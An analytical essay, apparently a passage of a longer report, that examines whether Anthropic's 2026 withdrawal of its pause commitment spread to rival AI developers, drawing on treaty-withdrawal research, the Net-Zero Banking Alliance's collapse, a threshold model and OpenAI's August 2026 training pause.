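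| Governments | May have accepted voluntary promises in place of rules | A safeguard they had not put into law | Their patience with self-regulation |
| The general public | Mostly did not know about it | Some protection, spread over everyone | Votes |
| Customers and shareholders | Relied on it little, if at all | Little, and shareholders may have gained | Money |

The groups with the strongest grievance are near the top of the table, and those that can do the most immediate commercial harm are at the bottom. This would explain why Anthropic could lose the trust of many people who follow AI safety closely and still raise a record sum from investors. In Schmidt's terms, the withdrawal was prominent but its harm was diffuse, like that of leaving an environmental treaty. He would expect most of the damage to stay within the same subject. So far that seems right, as critics discount Anthropic's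 next safety promise but companies and governments still deal with it. Anthropic signed the Paris Call in November, for example.

The fit is suggestive at best. It concerns one company over nine months, without a matched company that kept its promise, and Downs and Jones would have predicted much the same pattern from the idea that a party has several reputations. The penalty may also still come, because governments, the most powerful members of this arrangement, act slowly.

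A government that has lost faith in voluntary promises would naturally respond by legislating for every developer, and might not punish Anthropic in particular. Amodei has been asking for such legislation, so Anthropic could lose that government's trust and still get the policy it wants.

Staff are the closest equivalent to treaty members, because many took the job partly for what the company had promised, and they can leave. Resignations are a poor measure of their trust, since an employee with valuable shares has a strong reason to stay and say nothing. Recruitment would be a better measure. If safety researchers have turned down a larger share of Anthropic's offers since February, that would be the nearest equivalent to the missing ratifications Schmidt describes, but only the company has the figures.

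## Whether others follow

A withdrawal can do harm even if the withdrawing company loses nothing, because other companies may then drop the same promise. By the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers had weakened their promises to pause, and Anthropic's withdrawal in February was the best known of these changes. The others did not necessarily follow Anthropic, since at least one had moved before it did and all four were competing in the same market.

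### Telling spread from coincidence

One party's exit can spread to others through imitation or competitive relief. In imitation, a company sees a respected rival drop a promise and decides that the promise was unwise, or that dropping it has milder consequences than it had feared. In competitive relief, one party's exit makes the promise harder for others to keep, and they can ease that pressure by leaving too. For example, if one bank starts lending to coal companies again, the banks that still refuse lose business to it. Several parties may also leave in response to the same event, a common shock, but this doesn't count as spread because each would have left anyway.

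Imitation, competitive relief and a common shock should each produce a different pattern of exits over time. An imitator has to see the first exit and may wait to see how it turns out, so there should be a gap between the two. Imitation can also spread to companies that don't compete with the first one. Competitive relief depends on what the first company does after leaving. Its closest rivals should leave soon after it releases something it would previously have held back, and exits should speed up as more rivals leave. Exits caused by a common shock should cluster after it, and the parties most exposed to it should leave regardless of what others do.

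These patterns are easy to confuse when parties decide at different speeds. Suppose a new government takes office in January and three companies immediately start rewriting their promises. If the work takes them two, four and six months, they publish in March, May and July. To an outsider this looks like imitation, although none of them paid attention to the others. The date a company started drafting is therefore better evidence than the date it published, but companies seldom disclose when they started.

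### When states follow one another

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas seem to give two different answers to whether exits spread among states. In a 2019 statistical analysis of about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, they found that contagion, meaning that exits by some members make exits by others more likely, was one of the main factors linked to withdrawal, along with diverging preferences. In their 2026 brief, however, they write that contagion across countries is not the norm and that the vast majority of exits are one-offs.

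One member's exit can multiply the risk that others will leave, yet that risk can remain small. Suppose an organisation has 50 members, each with a 0.1% chance of leaving in a normal year. If one leaves and the risk for the other 49 triples to 0.3%, the chance that at least one of them follows within a year rises from about 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.997⁴⁹). A researcher with data on hundreds of such organisations would find a strong effect, even though nobody would follow that year in roughly six out of seven of them.

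A statistical link between exits can also come from a shared grievance. The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in 1982. Canada left that year, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2018. The two scholars think these countries disliked the same policy and lost patience with it at different times, rather than following a leader.

Upheaval in world politics explains many of the clusters of withdrawals. The Axis powers and some of their sympathisers left the League of Nations and other bodies between 1935 and 1940. The Soviet Union and its neighbours left several global organisations between 1949 and 1952. In 1979 the Iranian Revolution set off withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that dissolved the same year. A cluster can also be one country leaving several organisations, as Canada did when it cut its budget in the early 2010s.

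Other states are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries had followed by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. The brief calls this a virtual domino effect and suggests that a leading state's exit can reduce the benefits of membership or make it harder for the remaining members to act together. That would be a form of competitive relief, which fits steadily spaced exits over five years better than it would fit a single shock. But many European governments were also short of money in those years, so some of the eight might have left anyway.

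States also watch what happens to the first to leave. A bad outcome can deter others, and the same should be true of companies. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 was probably the first clear sign that dropping the promise had not ruined it commercially. If rivals were waiting for such a sign, some may still follow.

Even when several members leave, the organisation usually survives. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tracked 532 organisations from 1909 onwards in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death. The exception was founding members, whose departure can hasten it. Departures by economically powerful states seemed, if anything, to help an organisation survive, often because the members reformed it or the state came back. This is compatible with the domino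 effect, since a powerful state's exit can lead several members to leave and still frighten the rest into reform.

Anthropic is AI's closest equivalent to a founding member, because it published the first framework with a pause commitment. But each company owns its framework, so there is no organisation to dissolve, and California and the EU now require the largest developers to have one. Frameworks will therefore survive whatever Anthropic does, although the pause commitments in them have less legal protection.

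### Landmines, climate and banks

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would leave too. The three Baltic states gave the United Nations formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so all five were out by 20 February 2026.

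Finland and Poland gave notice after the Baltic states, but that doesn't show that they copied them. Poland was part of the original announcement, Finland had been reviewing its position since late 2024, and each country had to get the decision through its own parliament. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and cited the threat it posed after its invasion of Ukraine.

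This is close to a pure common shock, with some coordination, since governments that leave together share the criticism. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay, so exposure to the threat did not by itself determine which countries left. But if the exits had spread mainly by imitation, some countries far from Russia should have left too, and none did that year.

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and no other country had followed by the time the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, and Nicaragua and Syria joined the agreement in the following months. The agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered the second exit on 20 January 2025.

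Other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States left, although the domino argument would have predicted that they would follow the world's largest economy and second-largest emitter. But membership demands very little of a government, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A government that wanted to do less could do so quietly and remain a member, so continued membership doesn't show whether the American exits weakened other countries' efforts. The long delay before the first exit also gave other governments good reason to wait for the next American election.

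The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed. Banks founded it in April 2021 under United Nations auspices and promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump's re-election, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January 2025. Canada's largest banks began leaving on 17 January, and several Japanese banks left in March. In April the remaining members relaxed the alliance's temperature goal. HSBC left in July and Barclays on 1 August. The alliance suspended its work on 27 August and closed on 3 October.

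The American departures look mainly like responses to a common shock. Republican officials had been threatening members of such alliances with antitrust action, and their party was about to take power in Washington. The later departures are better evidence that some banks left because others had. British banks were much less exposed to American politics than Goldman Sachs was, and they left seven or eight months after it. Barclays gave other banks' exits as a reason for its own, saying that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Several of the banks that left, including HSBC, Citi and Bank of America, were founding members, so the collapse also fits the finding about founders.

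The banks differed from the treaty states in three ways. They competed for the same clients, so a bank that kept to the rules could lose business to one that did not. Much of the alliance's value came from having nearly every large bank in it, which is hardly true of a ban on mines. A bank could leave with a press release, while a state had to give six months' notice to leave the mine treaty and a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement.

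AI companies resemble the banks in most of these respects. They compete directly, they can change their frameworks at short notice, and a promise to slow down achieves much less if only one developer keeps it. Unlike the banks, they have no joint body whose decline everyone can see.

### A chain of five companies

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small difference between a few people can decide whether a whole crowd riots. The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose five companies, A to E, have promised to pause, and A drops its promise for reasons of its own. B will follow once one other company has dropped out, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A's exit then leads the other four to drop out one after another.

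If B waits for two exits instead of one, no other company follows A, because each is still waiting for at least one more. The table shows how many rivals must drop the promise before each company follows, in these two cases and in a third, where new pressure on the industry lowers every company's threshold by one.

| Company | Original thresholds | B waits for two | B waits for two, then a shock lowers thresholds |
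|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Companies that leave | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The number of companies that leave is weak evidence of how committed a typical company was. The companies are almost the same whether all five leave or only A does, with an average threshold of 2 in one case and 2.2 in the other. But an observer who saw all five leave would probably conclude that nobody in the industry had meant the promise, while one who saw only A leave would blame A.

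In the third case, the collapse required both the shock and A's exit. If A had stayed, B and C would have kept waiting for someone to leave first, and without the shock, A would have left alone. This may have happened with the banks, where an election lowered every member's threshold for leaving and a few large members left first.

One company can also stop the chain of withdrawals. If C in the first column had promised to stay whatever the others did, and kept its word, only A and B would have left. An unconditional promise therefore helps preserve the commitments of companies further along the chain, as well as the company's own. Many readers thought Anthropic had made such a promise.

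### Clauses that write the threshold down

Real companies seldom know their own thresholds, but some have put a version of them in writing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) announced the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

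In the example's terms, OpenAI's threshold is one. The difference between a threshold of one and a threshold of two is large when a company has several rivals. Suppose OpenAI has four, and each independently has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk model with poor safeguards. The chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the clause required two, the chance would be only about 5%. A company that wanted an exception for real emergencies could largely achieve this by waiting for a second rival to release such a model.

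OpenAI's conditions should make the clause harder to use than this calculation suggests, and outsiders ought to hear about any adjustment because OpenAI must acknowledge it. The clause is triggered only if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which the most careless company in the industry is most likely to do. Anthropic did not trigger it by removing its pause commitment in February 2026, because a broken promise alone is not enough and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

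Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw this as a weakness that all the developers share. They objected that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", which the institute thinks encourages a collective race to the bottom. That fairly describes what happens when every company's promise depends on the least careful company, but it leaves out that companies can use the same kind of condition to restrain one another. To do so, they need to see each other's safeguards, which they mostly can't do at present.

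### The order in which companies retreated

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when their models approached danger thresholds. Only five of the nine companies in the Index had published frameworks, including these four. The fifth, xAI, had promised less to begin with, as the reviewers found nothing in its framework that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

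Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the panel's harsher judgements, such as its complaint about moving goalposts. The texts are public, though, and anyone can put the main changes in chronological order.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
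| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widened its escape clause to cover capable rivals with weaker protections |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added its clause about rivals' releases |
| February to August 2025 | xAI | Weakened its framework without explanation |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made its threshold for AI research vaguer |
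| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its general pause commitment |
| During 2026 | Google DeepMind and Meta | Published further revisions |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training and said it was rewriting its framework |

Google's pledge covered how customers could use AI, not when the company would hold back a model, so it is weak evidence about pause commitments. The institute notes that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Demand from defence ministries, which every company could see, probably contributed a lot to these changes.

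### What the order of events can show

The Index's reviewers criticize OpenAI for making its requirements depend on competitors. Anthropic's withdrawal cannot have caused that change, because OpenAI made it ten months before Anthropic removed its promise in February 2026. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The withdrawal may well have made frameworks less credible to readers, but it did not start the retreat from them.

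Anthropic's wider escape clause of October 2024 is a more plausible influence on OpenAI, which adopted a clause based on the same idea six months later. The timing and similarity are consistent with imitation, but also with two companies independently reaching the same solution to the same legal problem. OpenAI does not mention Anthropic in its post.

Rivals' changes in 2025 probably did not first give Anthropic the idea of withdrawing. Its staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, before Google dropped its pledge and before OpenAI published its clause. Those changes may still have made it easier to win the argument for the new policy.

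That leaves the later revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta as the main possible cases of companies following Anthropic. Zhu's comparison places Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 after the start of 2026, when California's law took effect. The Index lists both companies among the four, but its summary does not identify which revisions put them there, and Google had already loosened some of its wording in 2025.

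Competitive relief is the least convincing explanation for these two. It would apply only if Anthropic had gained an advantage by doing something its old policy forbade. In the weeks after the withdrawal, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and then withheld Mythos from the public, so rivals faced little new pressure. Imitation is more plausible, because the company with the best reputation for safety had shown that it could drop the promise. An executive at Google or Meta who wanted to loosen a framework would have found that useful in an internal argument.

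New legal duties explain the timing at least as well, because they gave every company a reason to reopen its policies in the same period. The institute says that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched the new rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic had already written a separate compliance document.

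The law does not explain why they also weakened their promises to pause. Competition and Washington's dislike of regulation are more plausible explanations, and both affected all four companies. As in the example, these pressures could have lowered every company's threshold for leaving, so that Anthropic's exit was enough to move one that was already close. The order of events is consistent with that account, but also with the possibility that Google DeepMind and Meta would have made the same changes if Anthropic had done nothing.

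Barclays cited the other banks' departures when it left, which is better evidence of influence than a sequence of dates. Comparable evidence for AI would be a Google or Meta document that names Anthropic's change as a reason, or a draft from 2025 that already contained the weaker wording. As far as is publicly known, neither exists. Without such evidence, the claim that Anthropic's withdrawal spread to its rivals is only a reasonable guess about one or two companies.

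### OpenAI's pause and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence that the promise was not collapsing across the industry. Under its framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

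In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A monitor now alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

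Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing. The published summary of the framework describes a slightly weaker commitment. It requires safeguards during development and leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, after advice from an internal safety group. Still, if the safeguards aren't ready, pausing is the obvious way to comply.

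Six months after Anthropic gave up its general promise, its largest rival, OpenAI, did roughly what such a promise would have required. If companies simply imitated each other, OpenAI would have done the opposite. Its restraint is less impressive if it could not have used its rival clause, and it probably couldn't, since the clause applies only if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI was free to rewrite its framework before Astra reached the threshold, and it did not.

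The pause had other causes besides the framework. OpenAI's account begins with two developments, the breach of Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, and the company stopped some work immediately after the breach. Axios noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. Anthropic was still saying in mid-August that its most capable models did not need a pause, but at the end of the month it disclosed that it had paused part of its training after its own incidents. Both companies had just learned that their models could break into real systems. This common shock pushed them towards restraint, and few people would say that one was copying the other.

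OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had largely imagined in 2023. Anthropic also replaced its policy when its models came close to the levels where a pause was likely, but OpenAI has so far differed by applying its old rule first.

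OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its framework by early December. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and it still applied the existing framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The post also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. On 17 November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted risks into the April 2025 categories and levels.

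A binding rule along the lines of the September post would be stricter than the current framework, because it would apply to every frontier run of this kind and not only to models at the Critical level. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the rule may be closer to Anthropic's Roadmap goals than to Anthropic's old promise. OpenAI may also keep or drop its requirement to have safeguards in place while Critical models are being developed. If it keeps the requirement, the company with perhaps the most to gain from following Anthropic will have declined to. If it drops the requirement, people will say that it followed Anthropic, although the breach, the new capabilities and the age of the document would each have given it a reason to revise.
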